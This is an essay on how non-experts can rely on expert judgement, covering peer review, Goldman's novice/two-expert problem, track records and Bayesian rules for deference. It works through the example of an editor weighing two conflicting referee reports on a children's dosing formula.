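# Relying on experts you cannot check: deference, delegated review and the limits of peer review

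## What does it mean to rely on a judgement you cannot check?

People act every day on technical claims they cannot judge. A patient takes a drug on a doctor's word, and a minister approves a dam because engineers tell her it will hold. Philosophers call this deference, which means adopting an expert's opinion, wholly or partly, because it is the expert's. When the stakes are high enough, people often add delegated review, in which they ask a third party with the relevant skill to examine the claim and report on it. Examples include peer review at scientific journals and much of the work of the panels that advise governments and funding agencies.

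Suppose an editor at a pharmacology journal receives a manuscript that derives a formula for calculating safe doses of a drug for children from trials on adults. The derivation is eleven pages of mathematics that she cannot follow, so she sends it to two specialists. One replies that the derivation is correct and recommends publishing the paper. The other recommends rejecting it, saying that a step on page six relies on an assumption about how the kidneys clear the drug, and that this assumption is false for infants. Both specialists hold good university posts and sound sure of themselves.

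The two specialists are the reviewers (journals call them referees). The authors are experts, or at least present themselves as experts. The editor reads the reports and bases a decision on them. She is also a decision-maker in a wider sense, meaning someone who must act on a technical claim she cannot judge directly. If she publishes, a hospital committee that sets children's doses may soon be in the same position.

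She is a novice on the matter of page six, even if she has run clinical trials for twenty years. In *Experts*, a study of how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, the philosopher Goldman (2001) uses "novice" for someone who has no opinions in a field, or none she trusts enough to settle a dispute in it. He adds that she lacks the time, money or ability to change this before she has to decide. A scientist judging a colleague in the same specialty has an easier job, because he can compare the colleague's views with his own.

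### Plato's doctor and Hardwig's physicists

Plato raises this problem in the *Charmides* (W.R.M. Lamb's translation, 1927). Critias defines temperance as a knowledge of knowledge, so whoever has it should be able to tell who knows things and who does not. Socrates tests this definition with the example of a doctor. To find out whether a man really is one, you have to examine him on health and disease, and ask whether what he says is true and what he does is right. Nobody can pursue either question without knowing medicine, so only another doctor can tell the doctor from the pretender, and a general skill at recognising knowledge is not enough.

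Peer review adopts the solution that Plato leaves open. The editor cannot test the authors, so she asks people of the same craft to do it. But then she needs to know that the referees are real experts, and she is no better able to judge that than the layman was to judge the doctor.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) put this regress into a formula. Person A has good reasons to believe some proposition *p*. Person B does not have those reasons and perhaps could not understand them, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig argued that B's belief in *p* is then rational, even though B's evidence is about A, not *p*, and shows only that A has done the necessary inquiry. If B checks up on A by asking a third person, C, the formula gets longer: B now has good reasons to trust C, who in turn has good reasons to think that A's belief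 in *p* is well founded. Journal review fits this longer formula, with A as the author, B as the editor and C as a referee. Hardwig comments that B has not escaped reliance on experts and has "only extended and refined" it.

He also held that the chain must end with somebody who has the evidence. A chain can easily fail that condition without anyone noticing. If a referee skims the eleven pages and approves them because the authors are well known, the editor believes two parties have checked the derivation when only one has.

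Hardwig thought that laypeople who read up on a subject and decide for themselves usually make things worse, because they replace a tested opinion with a crude one. He allowed exceptions where the expert has an interest in the outcome or is acting in bad faith. He also granted that when experts disagree, a layperson with no way to rank them should suspend belief or, if she cannot do that, settle on "some admittedly nonrational basis". An editor cannot suspend belief for long, because never answering a manuscript amounts to rejecting it, so Hardwig's advice gives her little help when experts disagree.

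Scientists depend on one another in the same way. On Hardwig's account, experts are often laypeople in neighbouring specialties. His main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, on the production of charmed particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. The team then split into five groups to examine more than two million photographs, and isolated 47 events of the kind they wanted. One participant told Hardwig that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article was obtained. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory in the ways the result might require.

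In a second paper, published in 1991, Hardwig called such trust "at least partially blind", and Goldman points out that he then dropped the qualifier. Goldman thinks "blind" is too strong, because a novice may lack the expert's reasons and still have her own reasons to think the expert's are good. He imagines a driver resting in a parked car with eyes closed while someone nearby names the make and colour of each passing car. The driver may reasonably believe what he hears. If he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded, he should stop believing it, though he has learned nothing new about the cars. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice could gather about an expert, from the way the expert argues to the expert's track record.

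Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, separates two situations that Hardwig's papers tend to treat as one. In the first, every member of a team has good grounds for thinking that the others have done their parts properly. This case is easy to explain, because if I know that you know something, I can infer that it is true. In the second, nobody has such grounds, only an absence of warning signs. Kappel believes Hardwig had this second situation in mind when he wrote that scientists have "no alternative to trust, including trust in the character of its members". Kappel himself thinks trust can still yield knowledge there, provided that the person trusting discriminates between sources and withdraws trust when something looks wrong. The right test for the editor therefore seems to be whether she would have noticed if the favourable referee had not read page six.

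### Being an expert and being taken for one

A reader who trusts someone because others do is relying on that person's reputation. *Gender and Trust in Science* (2002) argues, against Hardwig, that a scientist's credibility may not reflect how trustworthy that scientist is.

Goldman distinguishes being an expert from being thought one. An expert, in his objective sense, holds many more true beliefs in a field, or many fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also possess a substantial body of truths, since someone could know more than a badly misinformed public and still know little, and must be able to use that knowledge to reach true answers to new questions. A reputational expert is someone widely believed, correctly or not, to be an expert in the objective sense. Grundmann, in his own *Experts*, illustrates the difference with charlatans, who have the reputation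 without the competence, and unrecognised geniuses, for whom the reverse is true.

Hardwig defined an expert as someone who has carried out sustained and relevant inquiry, whether or not the resulting views are true. He reasoned that if only people with true views counted as experts, it would often be impossible to say who the experts were, whereas an outsider can usually find out who has spent years studying a question. But he claimed that expert opinion is better only where sustained inquiry is an effective way to settle the question, which is harder for an outsider to judge. Franz Gall worked on phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, but Grundmann denies that he was ever an expert, because nobody can competently judge personality that way.

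Grundmann also describes a man who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend. The friend answers any question immediately, so the man can give correct answers on almost anything in the subject. Grundmann uses him as a counterexample to definitions of expertise like Goldman's, since the man has many true beliefs but is clearly not a mathematician. A good editor seems to be in a similar position. Her verdicts on pharmacology may be excellent as long as her referees are, but she could not reach those verdicts alone. She may still be an expert in what Goldman calls the weak sense, someone who knows the state of the evidence in a field and what its leading figures think of it, without being mostly right on the questions themselves.

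### From the manuscript to the words "peer reviewed"

The authors know the most about the claim, including which analyses they tried and abandoned and how carefully they collected the data. But they are badly placed to notice an assumption they have made for so long that they no longer recognize it as one.

The editor reads the manuscript first and decides whether it deserves outside review. World Bank researchers who compiled figures for economics journals in 2017 found that editors turned away between 21 and 66 percent of submissions at this stage, which journals call desk rejection. An editor can judge here whether the topic suits the journal and whether the paper looks competently made, but she cannot judge the eleven pages.

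Next she picks the referees, usually one to three. She has their publication lists, her memory of their earlier reports, and sometimes names the authors have suggested. She wants to know whether a candidate understands kidney clearance in infants and bears the authors no grudge, but a publication list shows little of that. Sometimes she cannot be sure who is writing to her. In 2015 the *Journal of the Renin-Angiotensin-Aldosterone System* stopped letting authors recommend reviewers after it received fake reports in the names of people authors had recommended.

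The referees have the skill that the editor lacks, but they see only the manuscript. Unless the authors supply the raw data, a referee has to trust that the measurements happened as described. Referees normally do not confer. Each sends back criticisms and a recommendation, and may add remarks for the editor alone.

Now the editor has two reports that conflict. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and a novice cannot check it from her own knowledge, and exoteric if it lies outside the field, where she may be able to check it. Whether the assumption on page six fails for infants is an esoteric question, but the editor can look up whether the hostile referee cited a study of infants or one of ten-year-olds. She can also ask for a third report, or send the objection to the authors and their answer back to the referee, and see how well each side responds.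 The decision is hers, though editors mostly follow the advice they get from referees.

If the editor accepts the paper, the hospital committee reads it in print. Its members can see who wrote the paper, which journal published it and that it was reviewed. At most journals they cannot see the referees' reports, so they do not learn that one of the two specialists thought the formula unsafe for infants. The committee sees the same "peer reviewed" label whether a paper's referees were divided or enthusiastic.

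### A recent habit with several jobs

Peer review has served as a general certificate for less time than many people assume. Elton, in *A Defense of Peer Review*, traces the practice to *Philosophical Transactions*, which began in 1665 and whose editor passed submissions to the Council of the Royal Society. But outside review became mainstream only in the 1950s, and *Nature* began requiring it in 1973 and *The Lancet* in 1976. When the editor of *Physical Review* showed one of Einstein's manuscripts to a specialist in the 1930s, Einstein protested that he had not authorised this and took the paper elsewhere. Elton gives two causes for the shift to outside review. First, government money for American science grew 25-fold between 1948 and 1953, and editors could not keep up with the papers that followed. Then members of Congress attacked the National Science Foundation for spending public money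 in secrecy, and hearings in 1975 helped to establish review by fellow researchers as the answer. Elton credits the historian Melinda Baldwin with linking those hearings to the standing of journal review. If she is right, peer review was from early on partly a way to reassure people who could not judge the science.

Journals ask referees to find errors, judge importance, improve the text and ration space. In experiments that planted mistakes in manuscripts, referees found only a small share of them. Two competent referees can disagree about a paper's importance without either having made a mistake. In a 2008 survey of 3,040 scientists that Elton cites, 90 percent agreed that review had improved their work, most often in its writing and presentation. A journal with few places must reject papers that have nothing wrong with them, and the American Psychological Association's figures for 2016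 show rejection rates of 49 to 90 percent at its journals. The hospital committee cares almost entirely about errors, but it sees only the decision to accept a paper, to which all four jobs have contributed in unknown proportions.

### Two ways of being wrong

A reviewer or editor makes a false acceptance by passing a bad claim and a false rejection by turning away a good one. Elton gives examples of both. Fraudulent papers on Alzheimer's disease diverted hundreds of millions in funding and years of work. *Science* and *Nature* both rejected Kary Mullis's paper on the polymerase chain reaction, the method of copying DNA that later won him a Nobel Prize. Mullis published in *Methods in Enzymology* instead, and Elton remarks that ground-breaking work nearly always appears somewhere, often a year or more late. So a false rejection by one journal among many mostly causes delay, while one by a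 body with no rivals, such as a drug regulator, can be final.

An editor's rule for handling disagreement between referees determines whether she more often accepts bad papers or rejects good ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that each referee approves 30 percent of bad papers and rejects 20 percent of good ones, and that the referees make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Bad papers accepted | Good papers rejected |
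|---|---|---|
| Publish only if both approve | 9% | 36% |
| Publish if either approves | 51% | 4% |

Neither rule is better in itself. The strict one seems wiser for a dosing formula, but if it keeps a sound formula from doctors, they will go on estimating children's doses by cruder methods.

On the same figures, a split between two referees gives the editor little information. Good papers get one approval and one rejection 32 percent of the time, and bad papers 42 percent. If half of all submissions are good, a split lowers the chance that this one is good from 50 percent to about 43. A favourable third report would then raise the chance to about 67 percent, and an unfavourable one would lower it to about 18. But these calculations assume that the referees err independently. If the first and third referees both learned the assumption on page six from the same textbook, the third referee's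 approval is much weaker evidence than it seems, and the editor has no easy way to find that out.

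## How can a layperson tell which expert to trust?

The editor could try to work out which of her two referees deserves more trust, instead of asking for a third report. Goldman calls this the novice/two-expert problem. He asks whether someone can have good reason to believe one expert over another while remaining a novice, and he compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, so he cannot check their stories against his own memory, but he can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how well each one sees.

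Goldman's five kinds of evidence might serve the same purpose for experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records. The editor could gather all five without learning any pharmacology, though each can mislead her.

### Judging the argument or the arguer

A layperson might read the hostile report and find it convincing. In what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, a listener accepts a conclusion because she has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support it. A novice can seldom do this. Some premises use terms she does not know. Others, like the objection about infants' kidneys, are in plain English, but she does not know how much they matter to the derivation or how an informed opponent would answer them.

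She can also judge the referee by how he handles the dispute, which Goldman calls indirect argumentative justification. Suppose she passes comments between the authors and the referee several times. The referee offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the authors present, but they never answer his evidence. She cannot tell whether his rebuttals are sound. One plausible explanation for the one-sided exchange is that he knows more about kidneys, so she infers that he is more likely to be right. Goldman counts this as a real but inconclusive sign of expertise. He puts much less weight on speed and fluency, although a quick answer may indicate that a speaker has met the point before.

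Fluency can also be bought. Goldman cites Scott Brewer, who warned in a 1998 *Yale Law Journal* article on scientific testimony that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it. The sophists of ancient Greece were paid well for it, and so are expert witnesses in legal systems where each side brings its own. Lawyers there have reason to choose witnesses for their polish before the jury sees any of them, so polish does little to separate the better expert from the worse.

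Grundmann describes a German television debate from January 2019 in which the smoother speaker had the weaker case. EU law capped nitrogen oxides in the air at 40 micrograms per cubic metre, and Germans were arguing over whether to ban diesel cars from cities. The German Society for Pneumology had reviewed some 400 papers and concluded that even lower concentrations harm old and sick people. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, and 113 co-signatories replied that, if so, smokers would die within months, because they inhale vastly more. On the talk show Köhler was quick and appealed to common sense, while the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann responded awkwardly with numbers and studies. Both men were professors, and the press reported that the audience was bewildered. Yet anyone who looked them up on Wikipedia would have found that Wichmann did research on nitrogen oxides and that Köhler,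 a hospital director, did not. This is one anecdote, with no count of how many viewers Köhler persuaded, but Grundmann also has a general reason to doubt that debating performance deserves much weight, which is that a quack may debate as well as a real expert, or better.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, keeps a narrower version of the test. She asks laypeople to watch for someone who repeats a claim after it has been publicly refuted and ignores the refutation, which they can recognise without knowing the subject. In her example, a denier of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist answers with fossils of the ancestors of whales, in which the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier then repeats that there are no transitional fossils,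 and anyone can see that he has not answered. If he had instead replied, wrongly, that two of the animals were reptiles, Anderson grants that a layperson could not have faulted him by this test, so it misses well-prepared pretenders.

### Agreement, credentials and interests

The editor could ask how many other pharmacologists share the hostile referee's view. Their agreement strengthens his case only if they would have been less likely to agree had he been wrong. For example, a hundred disciples who believe whatever their guru says add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

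Goldman treats third-party appraisals, such as ratings, prizes, posts and degrees, as another kind of agreement. When a university grants a doctorate, established members of a field certify that the candidate has mastered the methods they regard as fundamental and accepts what they regard as the basic facts, so the doctorate is about as trustworthy as the field. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's 1994 criticism that the mental health professions relied heavily on credentials despite doubtful scientific expertise. Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Citation counts can mislead too, since researchers often cite a paper because it is controversial.

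An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover than most other signs of whether to trust them. Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in the rival, and nothing else to go on, she should favour the rival. He cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap gives a reader who knows only that a drug company sponsored a report a reason to discount a favourable conclusion. It does not prove that the company reports were wrong, because companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs they expect to do well.

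Comparing the interests of two referees will not reveal a bias they share. Goldman worries about research communities that habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders in order to win funding. If paediatric pharmacologists did this, the editor could check both referees for drug-company money, find none, and still receive two reports with the same slant.

### Claims that become checkable

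Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, though at first it is hard to see how she could use them. She would have to score an expert's past answers, but she doesn't know the subject well enough to tell which answers were right.

His solution is that a claim is esoteric or exoteric only relative to somebody's position, and that position can change. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone standing in the street in Santa Fe on that day will know. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, onlookers can infer that she has some method they lack, even if they have no idea what it is.

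The same holds for repairs and treatments. A driver cannot say beforehand what will fix his car, but he can hear whether the engine runs after the repair. Success is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers. A doctor who finds a medicine that works has picked it out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a craft on the moon could have failed in indefinitely many ways. Novices can then extend their trust from experts they have checked to people those experts trained or vouch for. Goldman admits that novices often cannot check experts' records in time. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to compile the records of two opposing witnesses.

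### When everyone can see the record

Even a complete and correctly scored track record can mislead people. Huang's *Track Records* shows this with a computer model of a scientific community trying to estimate how often a coin lands heads. The scientists consider six possible answers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises her beliefs, some with more random error than others. Each also averages the opinions of the colleagues with the best records so far, anywhere from the top 5 percent to the top half. The scientists differ in how much weight they give those opinions relative to their own tosses.

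A scientist who gives heads a probability of *q* scores 1 − (*q* − 1)² if the coin lands heads and 1 − *q*² if it lands tails. Her track record is her average score, and everyone can see it.

In an invented example, a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads. Ann estimates this correctly, while Bob believes the chance is 0.8. Ann scores higher in the long run, averaging 0.76 to Bob's 0.72, but on each toss that lands heads, Bob scores 0.96 and Ann only 0.84. Bob therefore has a 60 percent chance of being ahead after one toss and about a 17 percent chance after ten. If colleagues start taking his advice during those ten tosses, they adopt his error.

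Huang compared this community with one in which scientists ranked each other by record but formed their beliefs alone. Over 600 runs of 100 tosses each, the scientists who listened to the top performers ended up less accurate on average. Rank in their community was also a much weaker guide to accuracy, which made its experts harder to recognise. More tosses did not fix this, because scores hardly differ once opinions have converged. When the true chance is 0.7, someone who believes 0.72 scores on average only 0.0004 per toss worse than someone who believes 0.7.

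Huang tried two remedies. When the scientists ignored one another for the first 50 tosses, the community became much more accurate once they began to listen. Accuracy improved only modestly when half of them chose at random whom to listen to. Either remedy would be hard to carry out in real science, because experiments are expensive and each researcher has good reason to follow whoever has succeeded so far.

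This model includes no complete novice, so it does not directly test a layperson who tracks experts' records from outside. It is relevant to the popular shortcut of trusting whomever the scientists themselves trust. The danger also depends on how fast reputations form. Huang discusses a similar model by Bruner and Holman in which agents choose whom to consult nearly at random for a long period and learn slowly. In that model, the unreliable agents end up consulting the reliable ones.

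### Fields where feedback never comes

Laypeople often cannot judge an expert's track record. The philosopher Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a driver's brake pads. If the new pads work, the driver knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. To find that out, he would need something like a trial that randomly assigned many drivers to mechanics. Track records are even harder to judge in public policy. One group of researchers attributed more than 250,000 additional cancer deaths in OECD countries to the recession that began in 2008, while others find that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession. If experts cannot agree on how a past recession affected mortality, a novice has little hope of judging the accuracy of their forecasts about the harm from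 lockdowns.

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, sorts whole fields by whether outsiders can test them. He calls a field obvious if it produces results that an average adult can recognise as successful, and subtle if it does not. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because planes rarely fall out of the sky, which gives outsiders a reason to respect the field's licences and peer review. Number theory is probably subtle, since Nguyen says he could not tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage.

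A subtle field, whose experts a layperson cannot test directly, gains credibility when an obvious field, whose successes anyone can see, depends on it. Nguyen cannot judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and their reactors work. He calls a subtle field that no obvious field depends on a cognitive island, where only an expert can recognise an expert. He thinks the most likely examples are morality and aesthetics.

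According to Nguyen, people on a cognitive island can still use advice, but they cannot count on it to correct their own mistakes. Someone with fairly good moral judgement will tend to choose a good adviser and improve. A member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who makes him worse, and this may happen even if he is diligent and honest.

Anderson is far more optimistic. She assumes a layperson with a high-school education and a web browser, who reads only the first few search results and the pages they prominently link to. This person can rank anyone who makes a scientific claim by expertise, from laypeople, through holders of science degrees and doctorates in other fields, to active researchers in the field and its leaders. They can also look for conflicts of interest, selective use of data and evasion of peer review. They can then use literature surveys, polls of researchers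 and statements by scientific academies to check whether the trustworthy experts agree.

Anderson tried this on climate change. Through Wikipedia, she found a 2004 survey of the scientific literature by Naomi Oreskes, in which 75 percent of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25 percent took no position, and none rejected it. She concluded that citizens can tell whom to believe, but that Americans who got this question wrong were often not inclined to use that ability. She blamed irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings offend one's values.

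Ranking experts by their degrees, journals and prizes is only as reliable as those credentials. In a field where only experts can recognize other experts, which Nguyen calls a cognitive island, a novice could use the ranking just as easily but would learn only whom people in the field admire. Most sciences are not that isolated, but some fields come close for a time. Nguyen calls such a field a cognitive swamp, and his example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, which Elijah Millgram suggests outsiders could not check.

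Pharmacology as a whole passes Nguyen's test, because patients can often tell whether a drug has worked. So the editor has some reason to respect her referees' credentials. But the formula for children's doses might fail in a way that hospitals would take years to notice, and there is no consensus about it yet. In that situation Anderson, like Hardwig, tells laypeople to suspend judgement, which doesn't help an editor who has to make a decision.

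### The case for giving up

Levy accepts that all of Goldman's criteria identify real signs of reliability, but he denies that a novice can use them to settle a long-running dispute, because by then both sides show those signs. The campaign against climate science, for example, had practised debaters and could call on Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Its members dismissed the scientific consensus as groupthink and answered critics who mentioned oil money by saying that climate scientists depend on grants.

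To answer the charge of groupthink, a novice would have to know whether climate scientists rely on each other too much. All scientists rely heavily on each other. A biologist who has never worked on evolution accepts the theory partly on trust, and is right to. The healthy amount of reliance varies by specialty, and Levy thinks only insiders can judge it. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert passes judgement in a field outside her own, as when a virologist decides whether lockdowns are worth their economic cost. Most agree that this makes her judgement suspect. Levy argues that a novice who judges between experts is also trespassing, with even less preparation.

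Levy says people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. When checking credentials, someone who trusts the big universities will trust their professors, and someone who trusts a dissident network will trust the doctors it recommends. Further checking will not help a person who starts out trusting the wrong institutions, so Levy would stop coaching novices and instead change their surroundings to make reliable sources easier to see. He wants equivalents of the trade associations and stock exchanges that grew up to vouch for strangers when buyers no longer knew sellers personally.

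A reviewer of Levy's article objected that novices can check whether a supposed expert belongs to a long chain of teachers, students and citations, as real experts do and cranks do not. Levy replied that this check exposes cranks but not skilled imitators, who recruit people with excellent pedigrees and blame gatekeepers for any gaps.

A better reply is that laypeople can check some expert claims for themselves. People in the street in Santa Fe will not need to trust astronomers to see the sky go dark during the eclipse. People with very different loyalties can also see equally well whether planes stay up and engines start. So at least some trust in experts rests on evidence that does not itself depend on trust. Levy grants that some track records are easy to judge, but says that disputes about them do not last, because everyone has already used the evidence. That is probably true, but it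 also means that the disputes he examines are the ones that remain after the criteria for judging experts have settled the others. The criteria's failure in those disputes is therefore little evidence of how often they succeed.

The editor's dispute also differs from Levy's hardest cases in that nobody has spent money to make the weaker side look strong, and she chose both referees herself. She needs only some reason to favor one side, not a verdict on infant kidneys. A referee who answers every objection while the authors answer none gives her a modest reason. Levy would say that if two competent specialists disagree honestly, the question is hard and she should not favor either side strongly, which seems right.

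Grundmann offers laypeople a starting point that mostly survives Levy's argument. Because science at its best selects people by training, open competition and criticism, laypeople should presume that working scientists have at least minimal expertise and follow the consensus among them. They should drop that presumption if they learn that a field has stopped working this way, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko. Levy could rightly call this extending trust. It is sensible guidance for someone who already trusts science, but it offers little to someone who does not.

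### How people choose in practice

Philosophers have mostly discussed how laypeople ought to choose experts, but whether laypeople pick the better expert more often than chance is an empirical question. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) reported that there was still no systematic empirical account of how laypeople choose the experts they trust. The paper drew instead on research into how people judge messages in general, which Hugo Mercier reviewed in 2020. Mercier found that people consider whether a source was in a position to know, whether it has been right before, how many others agree, and whether it has an incentive to be careful. People also weigh the arguments and check whether the message fits what they already believe.

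This is close to Goldman's list, and it supports Levy's claim that people use such criteria without instruction from philosophers. It does not show how well they use them. Checking a claim against existing beliefs seems the most likely to backfire, because a true but surprising claim will fail. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also point to large groups who follow anti-science gurus, and note that these lapses follow social and cultural patterns rather than occurring at random.

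A direct test would need questions that experts once disputed and that events have since settled. Researchers could show laypeople what two rival experts said at the time, give one group the experts' credentials and another group their earlier track records, and count how often each group picked the expert who turned out to be right.

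## How far should expert opinions move you, and when do several count for more than one?

Suppose a specialist the editor has reason to trust endorses the formula for children's doses. The editor still has to decide how confident this should make her. As an invented example, say that 30 percent of the dosing formulas that reach her journal are sound, and that this specialist endorses 90 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the unsound ones.

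Out of 1,000 formulas, the specialist would endorse 270 of the 300 sound ones and 140 of the 700 unsound ones. That makes 410 endorsements, of which 270, or 66 percent, are correct. So the editor's confidence should rise from 0.30 to 0.66. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result. If H is the claim that the formula is sound, then

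P(H | endorsement) = (0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

The answer is lower than 0.9, the figure people often expect because the specialist recognises 90 percent of sound formulas. Most formulas are unsound, and she mistakes a fifth of those for sound ones, so they make up a sizeable share of the formulas she approves.

This calculation treats the specialist's opinion as evidence and combines it with what the editor already believed. Some philosophers think this is the wrong way to use an expert's opinion.

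### Should the expert's opinion replace your own reasons?

Linda Zagzebski holds that someone who recognises an authority should let the authority's belief replace her own reasoning, an idea she adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. She treats the authority's word as a preemptive reason, which replaces a person's other reasons. A driver who stops at a red light may know she is late, but she does not weigh that against the law. Lackey sets out this view in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* in order to reject it.

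Raz argues for this from track records. Suppose the editor would judge 60 percent of formulas correctly on her own, the specialist judges 80 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. The editor will be right 80 percent of the time if she always adopts the specialist's verdict, but only 70 percent if she sides with herself in a random half of their disagreements. Zagzebski adds experiments in which subjects predict whether a light will flash green or red, and green comes up 75 percent of the time. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green about 75 percent of the time, so they are right on only about 62 percent of flashes if the order is random.

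The replacement view is hard to defend when an authority says something outrageous. Lackey imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morals and hears from him that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces everything else she knows about men and women, she has no way to see that he is wrong. Zagzebski responds with the example of a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient is surer that this is too many pills than that the doctor is a good guide, so she can stop treating him as an authority. Lackey objects that making this comparison requires weighing evidence, which the theory was meant to rule out. *Preemptive Authority* describes a vision scientist who announces that she is invisible, which most people would take as a reason to doubt her expertise. The replacement view also gives little guidance when two authorities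 contradict each other, as the editor's referees do.

Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their word with all our other evidence, much as jurors do with expert witnesses. She points out that this need not make anyone less accurate. If the editor gives the specialist's word enough weight that it always outweighs her other evidence, she will be right 80 percent of the time too. She can do better by following the specialist except when she knows the specialist is wrong.

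Weighing an expert's opinion against your own works badly when your judgement is what's at fault. Lackey describes a man who knows that he is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If he weighs her word against his own impressions, the prejudice that distorted those impressions may also distort the weighing. He could decide to give her word overwhelming weight, but he would have to stick to that decision when she seemed wrong to him. He may do better with a rule of always believing her.

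The two views often give the same answer. If the specialist already has all the editor's information and uses it better, the editor's own reasons add nothing once she knows the specialist's opinion. Her reasons matter when she knows something the specialist does not.

### Adopting someone else's probability

Philosophers express complete deference as a rule about probabilities:

P(H | the expert's credence in H is x) = x

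Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the example of a weather forecaster. When he supposes that her probability for rain is 60 percent, his own credence, or degree of belief, that it will rain is also 60 percent.

This is consistent with the calculation that gave 0.66. A specialist who knew the 30 percent figure and her own error rates would report a probability of 0.66 rather than 0.9 after approving the formula, and the editor could adopt her probability unchanged. The editor has to do the arithmetic herself only because referees send verdicts instead of probabilities. If an adviser will say only that a risk is "high", the editor has to do the arithmetic and also guess what "high" means.

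Elga points out that someone who defers completely is deferring to two things, the expert's information and her judgement, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. They can come apart. A drunk forecaster may have excellent data and draw the wrong conclusions from it. A sober one may reason perfectly and lack a crucial fact. Suppose she puts the chance of rain at 5 percent because she doesn't know that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should not adopt her 5 percent, but he can still use her judgement by asking what she would think if she knew about the seeding. If P′ is the forecaster's set of probabilities and X is his extra information, the rule becomes

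P(H | the expert has P′) = P′(H | X)

The editor can often apply this by telling the specialist what she knows. If a hospital has written to her about overdoses in infants, she should forward the letter and ask the specialist again.

Elga thinks it is rarely right to defer completely to an expert. If a weather forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Also, nobody can be certain that they have chosen a good adviser.

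A rule of deferring to whoever is best informed also fails when that expert might doubt that she is the best informed. Ann, for example, may be the best informed but only 70 percent sure of it. Under the rule, you should suppose that she is the best informed and adopt all her opinions, including her 70 percent confidence that she is. But on that supposition, you should be certain that she is.

A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show in *Deference Done Better* that this is too weak. Suppose either A or B is true, and an expert always gives the true one a probability of 20 percent. If she learned that she was the expert, she could work out which was true, so the repaired rule allows you to defer to her. Yet anyone who let her place their bets based on her actual opinions would lose every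 time.

Dorst and colleagues propose a test based on decisions. You defer to an expert if, before hearing what she thinks, you would rather have her opinions settle any decision than settle it with your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t

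For a single claim, this means that if you learn the expert is at least 80 percent confident, you should be at least 80 percent confident too. You do not have to match her number exactly.

An expert's probabilities can be worth acting on even if they are a little off, as real experts' usually are. *Local Trust* describes an imaginary expert, Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75 percent but whose probabilities are still better to act on than one's own. Suppose a referee judges 100 papers. She gives 20 of them a 100 percent chance of being sound, and all 20 are. She gives another 20 a 75 percent chance, and 14 are sound. She gives the other 60 a 10 percent chance, and 6 are sound. Her 75s should have been 70s, so an editor who knows her record should not adopt them unchanged. But if the editor wants to publish any paper with more than a 72 percent chance of being sound, she still does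 better by relying on the referee's probabilities. Without them, the editor would give every paper a 40 percent chance and publish nothing. With them, she publishes 40 papers, of which 34 are sound.

You can also defer to someone on one subject but not on others. Dorst and colleagues would trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

### When a second endorsement counts

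A second specialist, with the same error rates as the first, also endorses the formula. If she judges formulas separately from the first, she will endorse 243 of the 270 sound formulas that the first endorsed, and 28 of the 140 unsound ones. Then 243 of the 271 formulas with two endorsements are sound, and the editor's confidence should rise to 0.90.

Averaging the two specialists' probabilities would not have shown this, because each would have reported 0.66 and the average would also have been 0.66. Each specialist's 0.66 reflects only her own evidence, and the two pieces of evidence together are stronger than either alone.

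The rise to 0.90 requires the specialists to be conditionally independent, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, one specialist's verdict gives no further information about the other's. Conditionally independent specialists may still agree often, because both respond to the truth. In this example, the second specialist endorses 41 percent of all formulas but about two-thirds of those the first has endorsed. Conditional independence excludes only agreement for reasons other than the truth, such as copying.

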